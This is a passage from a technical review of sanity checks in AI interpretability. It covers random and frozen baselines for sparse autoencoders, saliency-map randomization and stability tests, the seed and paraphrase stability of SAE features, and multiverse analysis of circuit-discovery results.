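Single-word features probably account for much of this. A feature that responds only to the word "because" is easy to explain accurately, and a random network can support such a feature because the same word always enters as the same vector. The noise control removes that regularity. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words and word fragments. In the trained model, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not grow. The noise control also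 had a high spread, so the measure isn't sufficient by itself, but it did show a difference between the trained and random models that the explanation scores did not.

The reason SAEs work so well on random networks is less clear, and Heap and colleagues leave the question open. One possibility is that language is already sparse, with only a few of many concepts present at a time, and random layers preserve this. If an activation x is a sum of a few features, x = Dz with most entries of z zero, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed but the same few features are active. Another possibility is that random networks add sparsity of their own. In toy experiments, a small random network's outputs were almost as sparse for plain noise as for sparse inputs.

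The results also depend on the randomization method and the data. The models with redrawn weights came closer to the trained model than the true starting point did, probably because their weights were the same size as the trained ones. An earlier study of chess, which Heap and colleagues cite, found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues tested only Pythia models, and they claim only that a high average explanation score doesn't show that SAEs learn anything extra from a trained model, not that SAEs learn nothing extra.

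### Random features in a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines which features are active and how strongly, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction and adds up the active ones to rebuild the activation. Training normally shapes both. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

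- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and fixed, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine what each feature responds to, and only the activation threshold and the decoder learn.

They used layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, with 73,728 features for each Gemma SAE and 131,072 for each Llama SAE. Interpretability was again measured through explanations. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, described 200 features and then predicted from each description which of 100 passages activated the feature. Sparse probing picks the one feature that best separates texts with and without a concept, and measures how accurately it does so. Causal editing takes a sentence such as "Paris is in France" and replaces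 some of the feature values for Paris with those for Tokyo. The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there, and the score averages success on these two parts.

The fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 on interpretability against 0.87 for the best baseline, 0.72 against 0.69 on sparse probing, and 0.72 against 0.73 on causal editing. But the best baseline was not the same one each time. These are the results for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma, where explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

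| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.570 | 0.785 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.659 | 0.638 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.554 | 0.728 | 0.641 |

No baseline performs as well as trained SAEs on every metric. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but falls well behind on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7 on interpretability. Across all models and SAE types, with three seeds each, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. Trained SAEs are usually better, but by much less than one would expect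 if the scores depended on having learned the right features.

The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point still has a component of length 0.6 that training can point anywhere, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues reply that in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions such a direction has practically no chance of reaching any particular target. They also raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which shrinks the free component to about 0.31. The editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. Most of the performance remains, but this baseline has clearly learned something, and so has the trained half of each of the other two baselines.

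An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5 on the editing test, because it never changes the country but leaves almost everything else alone. One baseline on Llama collapsed in training and reproduced none of the variation in the activations, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. Trained SAEs scored far above 0.5 only at layer 12 of Gemma, so the results from the other two layers provide little evidence about editing either way.

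A simpler weakness of probing is that, among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance, and the test reports the best match.

### Features that are known in advance

Nobody knows the true features of Gemma, so the baselines cannot show how many of them a trained SAE finds. Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. This is a positive control, because the analyst knows the features are there. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time.

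When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found a close match for only 3 of the 3,200. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because it fixes the number of active features for each input, which limits the other decompositions that training could settle on.

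On real Gemma activations, the random baselines for TopK were again competitive with the trained version. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success was an artefact of the artificial data. That doesn't quite follow, because they rely on the same scores they had just shown to be poor evidence of feature recovery. These scores cannot show whether TopK finds Gemma's real features.

The frozen baselines are evidence against the metrics, because if a score hardly changes when half of the SAE is random, a high score cannot show that the SAE has found meaningful features, though it may have. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation, not a verdict on SAEs. The artificial data are evidence against SAEs themselves, or at least against three types of them, since the right answer was known and they missed it. But the features in those data occurred independently,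 unlike real features. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best. At the sparser of two settings, the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest learned one was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train all three baselines on the same data, use several seeds, and compare scores on each measure separately. To serve as a pre-specified criterion, this recommendation also needs a threshold for how large a lead counts as a pass. The trained SAEs led by only 0.03 on two of the three headline scores.

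### Where randomization tests mislead

Binder and colleagues found that Guided BackProp, which does badly on the model-randomization test, does well on a test of faithfulness. They blurred the parts of an image with the highest values in a method's map and measured how far the network's score for the class fell. The score fell further with Guided BackProp's maps than with those of the plain gradient, which had passed the randomization test.

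Part of the reason is that the test rewards noise. A common measure of similarity between two maps A and B contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of independent random noise have a covariance of zero, so they count as about as different as two maps are likely to be. A "method" that ignored the network and returned fresh noise every time would therefore pass with an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks are themselves noisy, which may have helped the gradient method to pass.

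The other reason is that randomizing the top layers changes a network less than one might think. Many networks have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized layers in one such network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should also remain similar. Even without skip connections, if the lower layers ignore some part of the image, no change higher up can make the network respond to it, and regions with strong activations tend to keep contributing most to the output. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check on whether a map depends on the weights at all, but not as a way to rank methods, because a map that changes more isn't necessarily better.

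The choice of images can also decide the result. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image from the MNIST set of handwritten digits contains only a digit, so a random network's map may well highlight the digit, as should the correct map for a trained network. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image contained two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided BackProp highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random network.

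Guided BackProp's maps can therefore depend on what a network has learned, though they may not show this on ordinary images. The evidence is mostly example maps, but a few clear examples are enough to refute a claim that the method never responds to what was learned. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that, because the plain gradient passed the same tasks, the redesigned test gives no reason to prefer either method and may be too weak to be of much use.

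The result of a randomization test can also depend on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied four saliency methods to three networks that locate objects in photographs, and scored by eye how much the maps changed under randomization. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of Guided BackProp scored 1 and the two versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5. The sample was only 15 images, but there is a mechanical reason for the difference in Guided BackProp's scores. The method discards negative gradients at ReLU units, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so there it computes the ordinary gradient. Tests of Guided BackProp on two networks may therefore be testing different calculations.

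### What a failure and a pass are worth

A failure is strong evidence if randomizing changed what the network does and if the trained and random networks have different correct explanations. Researchers can check the first condition by comparing the two networks' outputs, and arrange the second by choosing a task like the paired photographs. If the explanation still doesn't change, researchers shouldn't use it as evidence of learning, however convincing it looks. A pass is much weaker evidence because it rules out only the null the researcher chose. *The Dead Salmons* itself calls removing such artefacts "a low bar".

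Suppose the researcher's plan for the truth probe from the previous section also includes a null of 20 copies of the model, each with random layers and the original embeddings, and the researcher trains a new probe on each copy. If the real probe gets 85% of statements right on a new topic and the best copy gets 60%, p is 0.048, and the researcher can say that the model's trained layers help to separate true statements from false ones. If several copies also reach 85%, the probes can probably separate the statements by their wording, perhaps because more of the false ones contain "not". The real probe's accuracy would then no longer support a claim about what the layers compute.

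## Tests with changed inputs, data and random seeds

Unlike randomization tests, which check that an explanation changes when it should, these tests check that it stays the same under changes that should make no difference, such as faint noise in the input, a new random seed or paraphrased text. The analyst's own settings are a separate source of variation. The main difficulty is that the network sometimes computes its answer differently for an altered input, and a correct explanation will then change too. A criterion therefore has to include a check of whether the network's computation changed before the method is judged unstable.

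### Small changes to the input

The usual measure is Yeh and colleagues' sensitivity, often called maximum sensitivity. Researchers estimate it by sampling inputs within the distance r of the original, since they can't try them all. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, adds random noise between −r and r, recomputes the explanation each time and keeps the largest change. Adding samples can raise this figure but never lower it, so a plan has to fix the number of samples as well as r.

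Subhash and colleagues point out that maximum sensitivity is also hard to compare between methods, because the methods' scores can have different ranges. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) avoids this problem by comparing rankings, using either the rank correlation between two saliency maps or the number of top-scoring pixels the maps share.

The earlier warning about constant maps also applies to methods that people use. When Yeh and colleagues tested methods on ImageNet photographs, the one with the highest sensitivity (1.33) had by far the lowest infidelity (0.04). Smoothed Guided BackProp had the lowest sensitivity (0.41) and an infidelity of 0.15. A rule that kept only the least sensitive method would have rejected the one with the lowest infidelity, although the comparison favours that method because Yeh and colleagues designed it to minimise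 infidelity.

Random noise can also miss the worst case. Ghorbani and colleagues searched for it using 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. They altered each photograph in many small steps to change its saliency map as much as possible, while keeping the alteration too slight to notice and the predicted label the same. In their examples, the highlighted area moved to parts of the picture that a person would consider irrelevant.

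### Is the network unstable, or the method?

Ghorbani and colleagues trace much of this to the network rather than to the saliency methods. A deep network's decision boundary consists of many nearly flat pieces that meet at angles. When a small step crosses from one piece to the next, the gradient can point in a completely different direction.

A toy network that outputs the larger of its two inputs does the same. At (1.01, 1.00) the output is 1.01 and the gradient is (1, 0), which gives all the credit to the first input. At (1.00, 1.01) the output is still 1.01, but the gradient is (0, 1). Both maps are correct, and the reversal comes from the network itself, because its output now depends on the second input instead of the first.

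*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this tension as one between fidelity at a single point and fidelity averaged over its neighbourhood. If an analyst averages the toy network's gradient over nearby inputs, both maps become roughly (0.5, 0.5). This average is stable and describes the neighbourhood fairly, but it is wrong at each of the two points. The analyst therefore has to specify whether the claim is about a single point or its neighbourhood.

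Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, provide a case in which the instability lies in the method. They trained a network to read handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), then built a second network for the same images recoded from −1 to 0. The second network has the same weights, and new first-layer biases cancel the shift m:

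b₂ = b₁ − w·m

For example, suppose a neuron has a weight of 2 and a bias of 0, and the pixel value is 0.5. Its output is 1. If the input is shifted by −1, the pixel value becomes −0.5, and a second network with the same weight and a bias of 2 still outputs 1. The gradient is 2 in both networks, but gradient × input is 2 × 0.5 = 1 in the first and 2 × (−0.5) = −1 in the second. The two networks do the same computation, so the change of sign must come from the method.

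The plain gradient passed this test, as did Guided BackProp, which does badly when the weights are random. Integrated Gradients passed with a black starting image and failed with an all-zero one, because zero means black in one coding and white in the other. Defining the starting image by its appearance rather than its pixel values avoids this problem.

The predicted label stays the same in all of these cases, so checking that it is unchanged is not enough. In the toy network, even the output score is unchanged. Many networks use ReLU units, which are either on or off for a given input, and the gradient in these networks depends only on which units are on. A plan could therefore admit an altered image only if at least 99% of the units keep their state. It could then require that, in 95% of the admitted images, at least 80 of the map's 100 highest-scoring pixels remain in the top 100. The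 plain gradient would pass almost automatically, because nearly all of its instability comes from the network. The test is more informative about methods that add further steps, such as multiplying by the input.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) replaced one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. When they chose the token to disrupt the SAE features as much as possible, only about 20–30% of a text's most active features stayed the same. To check whether the language model's own representation of the text had changed too, they trained probes on its activations to detect a broad property of each text, such as whether a headline was about business. Across three models and four datasets, the edits raised the probes' miss rate by at most 4.5 percentage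 points.

The model therefore kept the broad meaning while many of the SAE's features changed, which suggests a weakness in the SAE. But the check is coarse, because a change in one word's meaning should change the features for that word even when the headline is still about business.

Ordinary edits had less effect. Replacing one word with a synonym left 66–73% of the most active features unchanged, and it did not switch on or off any of the individual features that Li and colleagues tracked. So a claim about a few strong features may pass a test that a claim about the whole list of most active features would fail.

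### New random seeds

SAE training starts from random weights, so an obvious test is to train the SAE again with a different seed. The features come out in a different order each time, so the analyst has to match them across runs. Cosine similarity measures how closely two features' directions agree, and is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

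Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, count a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder both pair it with the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, only 42% of features were shared. With 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Among nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many unmatched features had good explanations, so a good explanation doesn't show that a feature will reappear in another SAE.

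Smaller dictionaries are more consistent across runs. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match in a second run fell from 91.8% with 512 features to 54.5% with 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) applies the 0.7 cut-off to an SAE with only 15 features, and reports that 93.3% matched on average across five seeds.

Results can depend heavily on the cosine similarity required to call two features "shared", and a cut-off of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees between them. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on smaller amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations. After 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder agreed on a counterpart for 67% of features, but only 2% of features also reached a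 cosine similarity of 0.7. After 50 million tokens, 29% did. The SAEs trained on less data already had reconstruction close to that of the full SAE, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that the features are reproducible.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should make consistency a standard part of SAE evaluation. Their score is an average instead of a count:

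score = average of |cos(a, b)| over all matched pairs of features a and b

TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had an average consistency score of about 0.80, which has been presented as evidence that high consistency is achievable. This is a best case, because the training settings were chosen from a range of options for their high consistency scores. Scores also varied widely between rare and common features. The rarest features, which were active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51, while the most common reached 0.96.

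Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ones, whereas Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. The results may differ partly because Song and colleagues' standard SAEs had many rarely active features, which lowered their average consistency. A plan therefore needs a rule about which features count. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, has a rule for identifying features that collapsed during training.

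The most detailed data come from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and calculated how often each feature in one SAE had a match of at least 0.7 in the other 95. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

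Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing features that were stable across seeds affected reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. Because unstable features are active less often, they removed four of them for every stable one, and the effect was still much smaller. On a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though the features could still receive high explanation scores. Seed stability can therefore distinguish trained networks from random ones in cases where explanation scores cannot.

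However, high stability does not make a dictionary good. In the same study, a standard SAE with 81% stable features explained 83% of the variation in the activations, while the TopK SAE, with 52% stable features, explained 89%.

For a claim about one feature, a plan could require the feature to reappear in all of a fixed number of new runs. If it reappears in five out of five, the true rate could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is at least 95% would take 59 successes in a row, and few researchers have enough compute to do that for a large model. A more realistic plan fixes a smaller number of runs and reports the lower bound on the rate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting seed stability alongside reconstruction error.

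### The same features or the same subspace?

Researchers disagree about what a second run has to reproduce. Song and colleagues want it to find the same features, though their order and scale may differ. Otherwise, researchers have to interpret every new dictionary from scratch, and a circuit built from one run's features may not exist in the next. Song and colleagues support this goal with a theorem that sparse data can determine a dictionary uniquely.

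One condition of the theorem is a large enough set of examples. For d features with k active at a time, the number it specifies is

k × C(d, k)²

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. For a toy dictionary with 16 features and three active, this is about 940,000. For the GPT-2 SAEs above, with 64 of 16,384 features active, it has more than 360 digits. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since their toy SAEs recovered the true features almost perfectly from 50,000 examples. But the theorem gives little reason to expect unique features from a real language model.

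Song and colleagues also report a simulation in which disagreement between runs was fairly harmless. They gave an SAE 160 features to represent 80 true ones. The features that best matched the true ones had an average similarity of 0.95 to them, but two runs scored only 0.77 against each other because each had found the true features and used the spare ones differently.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that features may also fail to match because two SAEs can describe the same plane, or subspace, with different directions. If a model stores a location as a point on a map, one SAE might use a north–south and an east–west direction, while another uses two diagonals. In GPT-2, the main directions covered by one run's unstable features captured those of other runs well. In artificial data where 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane, the SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the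 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable feature. Matching subspaces is also an easier test to pass, because the unstable features spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and two random subspaces of that size would overlap considerably. A criterion based on subspaces therefore needs a null control that uses random subspaces of the same size.

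A claim that a particular feature detects refusals requires that feature to reappear in the second SAE, while a claim that a layer encodes location within a certain set of directions requires only the subspace to reappear. Paulo and Belrose take the more modest view that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features a model truly uses. That view doesn't require the feature or the subspace to reappear, but it doesn't justify either claim. The analyst should choose the standard before training the second SAE, because someone whose features fail to match can usually find some subspace that does.

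### New data

Analysts usually label a feature by reading the passages that activate it. This can't reveal passages that should have activated the feature but didn't. To test for these misses, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 passages that activated a feature and had a language model write ten similar texts. They define the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that also activate it. A high value is good, unlike with maximum sensitivity for saliency maps.

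They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check whether poorly written texts explained these failures, people compared some of the texts that had failed to activate a feature with the original passages, without knowing each text's source. The judges rated 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% of real activating passages. As a negative control, they also rated texts written for unrelated features, and found none closely related.

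About 6% of these interpretable features therefore miss at least half of the texts they should detect. The true share may be higher, since Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that did not activate reliably on shortened versions of their own passages. Ten texts are also too few to judge a single feature, because five hits out of ten are compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 19% to 81%. A plan could instead require at least 90 hits out of 100, which would put the lower end of the 95% interval just above 80%.

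*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies one cause of such misses. A TopK SAE keeps only the k features with the highest scores, so a feature just above the cut-off can drop out when another feature's score rises slightly. In tests with paraphrased texts, features closest to the cut-off dropped out 94% of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6% of the time. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, although reconstruction improved. The SAE's selection rule may be mainly responsible in these cases, since a feature can disappear without much change in the model's representation.

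Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell as SAEs became wider, while Huang and colleagues found that width made little difference when they held k fixed. Huang and colleagues studied different models and much smaller SAEs, so both results may be right. They also note that some features respond to wording rather than meaning. A feature for the word "purchase" should switch off when a paraphrase uses "buy", so a paraphrase test is fair only for features claimed to respond to meaning.

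The features an SAE learns also depend on its training data. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on a single model using different kinds of text. As Lee and colleagues recount, a refusal feature that appeared with chat-formatted data did not carry over to web text. The model may well refuse in the same way regardless, and the difference could arise because web pages give an SAE few examples of refusal to learn from. A claim about such a feature should therefore name the SAE's training data, and a test of transfer should use prompts that the model actually refuses.

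Similarly, if the accuracy of the truth probe from the earlier example falls on a new topic such as chemistry, the probe may have failed, or the model may lack the information to tell true chemistry statements from false ones. The researcher can check by prompting the model to judge the statements directly, and the plan could include only those it judges correctly. A low score on those statements would count against the probe, while a high score would support a claim only about topics on which the model can tell true statements from false ones.

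## Tests with changed analysis choices

Two competent analysts can study the same network with the same software and reach different conclusions, because each has to choose a metric, an ablation method and a cut-off for importance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2020 neuroscience study by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, in which research teams analysed the same data to answer the same question and got different results. With a neural network, one analyst can run all the alternative analyses.

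Most of the evidence concerns circuits. A circuit can be a set of components or a set of particular connections between them, called edges.

### How the settings move a circuit's score

The most studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. The circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary", a task known as indirect object identification (IOI). To measure the circuit's faithfulness, researchers subtract the model's score for the wrong name from its score for the right one. They then ablate everything outside the circuit and calculate what percentage of that difference remains. Wang and colleagues published the circuit in 2023 and reported 87%.

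In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the measurement with other reasonable settings. Ablating single edges instead of whole components raised the score substantially. Ablating at every word position, instead of only those the circuit specifies, lowered it. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version that best matched the circuit's definition had a median well above 100%, which means the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the whole model did. Miller and colleagues also compared the ablation methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

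The result also depends on whether the percentage is calculated before or after averaging. Suppose the full model's score differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Averaging the differences first gives 4.5/5, or 90%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages gives (75% + 150%)/2, or 112.5%. On some IOI prompts the percentage ran into the tens of thousands. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied a similar measure and attributed such extremes mostly to its definition. It divides by the size of the model's own effect, so it becomes very large on prompts where that effect is tiny, even if the circuit is sound.

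Testing a circuit at a coarser level than the analyst used to find it causes a larger distortion. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared two ways to test circuits made of edges. The first keeps only the selected edges, while the second keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has a selected edge. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher with the second method, because it tests a much larger circuit than the analyst reported.

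The choice of ablation can also determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied tiny networks whose weights a compiler had written from known programs. One program reports what share of the characters so far are the letter x, and one of its edges carries only each character's position. Replacing that edge's activation with one from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every input, so the edge doesn't belong to the circuit. Replacing it with zeros removes the positions, so the edge does belong. Earlier researchers had searched with the first kind of ablation but scored the results against a reference circuit based on the second, so their three search algorithms seemed to make mistakes. When the reference circuit was based on the same ablation as the search, all three could recover it perfectly.

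Two analysts who disagree about that edge may both be right, since one counts working out positions as part of the task and the other takes positions as given. A test of analysis choices has to separate this kind of disagreement from one in which both analysts are answering the same question.

### Different settings, different circuits

Automated methods score each edge by how much the output changes when the edge's activation is replaced, average the scores over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges. Exact scores require separate runs for each edge, so researchers often estimate them from gradients with edge attribution patching (EAP). Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that even the exact scores in GPT-2 small varied a lot between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. The standard deviation of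 EAP's estimates often exceeded their mean. Small differences in procedure can therefore move many edges across the cut-off.

Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of EAP on a small Llama model, varying the estimator, the averaging method and the replacement value. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For each task, they used the most typical of the seven circuits as the reference. They measured error as the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model gave different answers.

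| Task | Edges in the circuit | Error | Lowest overlap with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a later year than the one given | 10–33 | 0.19–0.41 | 0.086 |
| Name the right person (IOI) | 3–12 | 0.69–0.82 | 0.071 |
| Match a verb to its subject | 16–25 | 0.73–0.76 | 0.531 |

The first row is the most troubling because six of the seven circuits had almost the same error, about 0.20, yet one of those six had 10 edges and shared only three of them with the 28-edge reference. The IOI result is less informative because those circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, and there is little reason to expect bad circuits to agree with each other. Differences in size also limit the Jaccard index, which would have been only 0.36 even if the reference had contained every edge of the 10-edge circuit.

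Two circuits with few edges in common may both support the same claim, such as that a behaviour depends on the model's later layers. People act on claims like this and rarely on a list of edges, so overlap isn't quite the right measure.

### Running every defensible analysis

Multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, tests the claim directly. The analyst lists the choices the study requires and the defensible options for each, runs every combination, and counts how many lead to each conclusion.

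For the truth probe from the earlier sections, a researcher could reasonably read the activations from any of four layers, summarise a statement's activations in any of three ways and train either of two kinds of probe, which makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 specifications. Suppose 18 of them support the claim that the probe works across topics, four contradict it and two are inconclusive.

The flip rate F is the chance that two specifications, picked at random, lead to different claims. If n is the number of specifications behind each claim and N is the total, then

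F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

where the sum runs over the claims. Here it is 1 − (18·17 + 4·3 + 2·1)/(24·23), or 0.42. The modal share is the proportion of specifications behind the most common claim, which is 18/24, or 0.75.

Mahale, whose *Explanation Multiplicity* supplied several examples of locked plans, turns the modal share into an acceptance rule. A claim is acceptable if

modal share ≥ 1 − α

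where α is the share of disagreement the reader will tolerate. The truth probe's claim would fail at a tolerance of 20% and pass at 25%. The two measures are closely linked when agreement is high. If 95% of specifications support one claim, the flip rate must be just under 10%, however the other 5% are divided. When agreement is lower, the flip rate adds information about whether the dissenting specifications share one rival claim or scatter over many.

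### 15,840 analyses of one task

Mahale's study concerns regulation under the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation on how their systems reach decisions. Circuit analysis is an obvious source of evidence for this documentation. Mahale also built Glassbox, a circuit-analysis toolkit for such audits, and so has a stake in how regulators treat this evidence, though the study's result does little to promote the toolkit.

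The study applied one software library to GPT-2 small and the IOI task. It varied seven choices, including the evaluation metric and the random seed, and took every option from a published implementation. A fixed program, rather than a person or a language model, converted each circuit into a structured statement for the documentation, based on the circuit's location in the network and its size. An analyst who worded each claim by hand could make the circuits seem to agree or disagree.

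Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a claim. The flip rate was 0.732 (95% interval 0.725 to 0.738), far above the threshold of 0.20 fixed in advance. The modal share was 0.411, so accepting the most common claim would mean tolerating 59% disagreement.

With this many specifications, the chance that two agree is almost exactly the sum of the squared shares of all the claims. The most common claim contributes 0.411², or 0.17, of the 0.27 total. The other 0.10 is what one would expect if the remaining specifications were split evenly among three or four other claims, so the disagreement isn't due to a few unusual settings.

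The evaluation metric had more influence than any other choice, but standardizing it lowered the flip rate only to 0.594. Even if a regulator prescribed a metric, two analysts would still disagree more often than not.

### Circuit size and the random baseline

Mahale had also planned a null control, which replaced the circuits with random sets of edges of the same sizes and repeated this 1,000 times. The registered hypothesis was that the real and random results would not be clearly separated. Mahale rejected it because the results were clearly separated, but the real circuits had the higher flip rate, at 0.732 compared with 0.677 for the random ones. This would make circuit discovery less consistent than choosing edges at random.

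This reversal comes from mixing circuits of different sizes. The sizes ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, and the procedure itself determined them, through a threshold rule. A random circuit with 1,000 or more of the model's 32,491 edges touches all 156 components, so it can produce only one claim. Almost half of the specifications gave circuits that large, which makes the random baseline look very consistent. Comparing circuits only with others of the same size removes the problem:

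| Edges | Specifications | Flip rate, real circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.454 | 0.733 |
| 20 | 489 | 0.338 | 0.662 |
| 50 | 519 | 0.464 | 0.731 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.579 | 0.658 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.512 | 0.637 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.426 | 0.142 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.513 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.571 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over all same-size pairs, the flip rate was 0.275 for real circuits and 0.423 for random ones, so real circuits are more consistent than chance. When Mahale also removed size from the claim, leaving only the location of the behaviour, the rate was 0.271 (0.255 to 0.286), still above the threshold.

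Only about a fifth of all pairs match in size, however, and nearly nine-tenths of those are pairs of 10-edge or 10,000-edge circuits. Pairs of the largest circuits never flip, because these circuits cover so much of the network that only one result is possible. Leaving out the two largest sizes raises the same-size flip rate to about 0.45 for real circuits and 0.70 for random ones. The 0.27 figure is therefore a poor guide to the flip rate for circuits small enough to be worth reporting.

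Size had a large effect on every pooled figure in the study, and holding it constant changed the flip rate far more than standardizing any of the seven planned choices. Size wasn't on the list of choices because it was a result of the analysis. A plan should therefore name any property of the output that could strongly affect the comparison, and require separate figures for each level of that property.

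### How much does the flip rate prove?

The study covers one small model and one task. A larger model has more places where a circuit could lie, but it isn't clear whether analysts would disagree more or less about the circuit. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper came out. The registered plan includes 924 combinations of settings and defines what would count as a failure to replicate.

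The flip rate also describes only the 48% of specifications left after the exclusion rule, which removed a larger share for some metrics than for others. A different mixture of settings would give a different rate. Adding specifications would lower the rate if most of them supported the most common claim, so Mahale can't conclude that the figure is a lower bound just because the library lacks some defensible options, such as a newer form of ablation.

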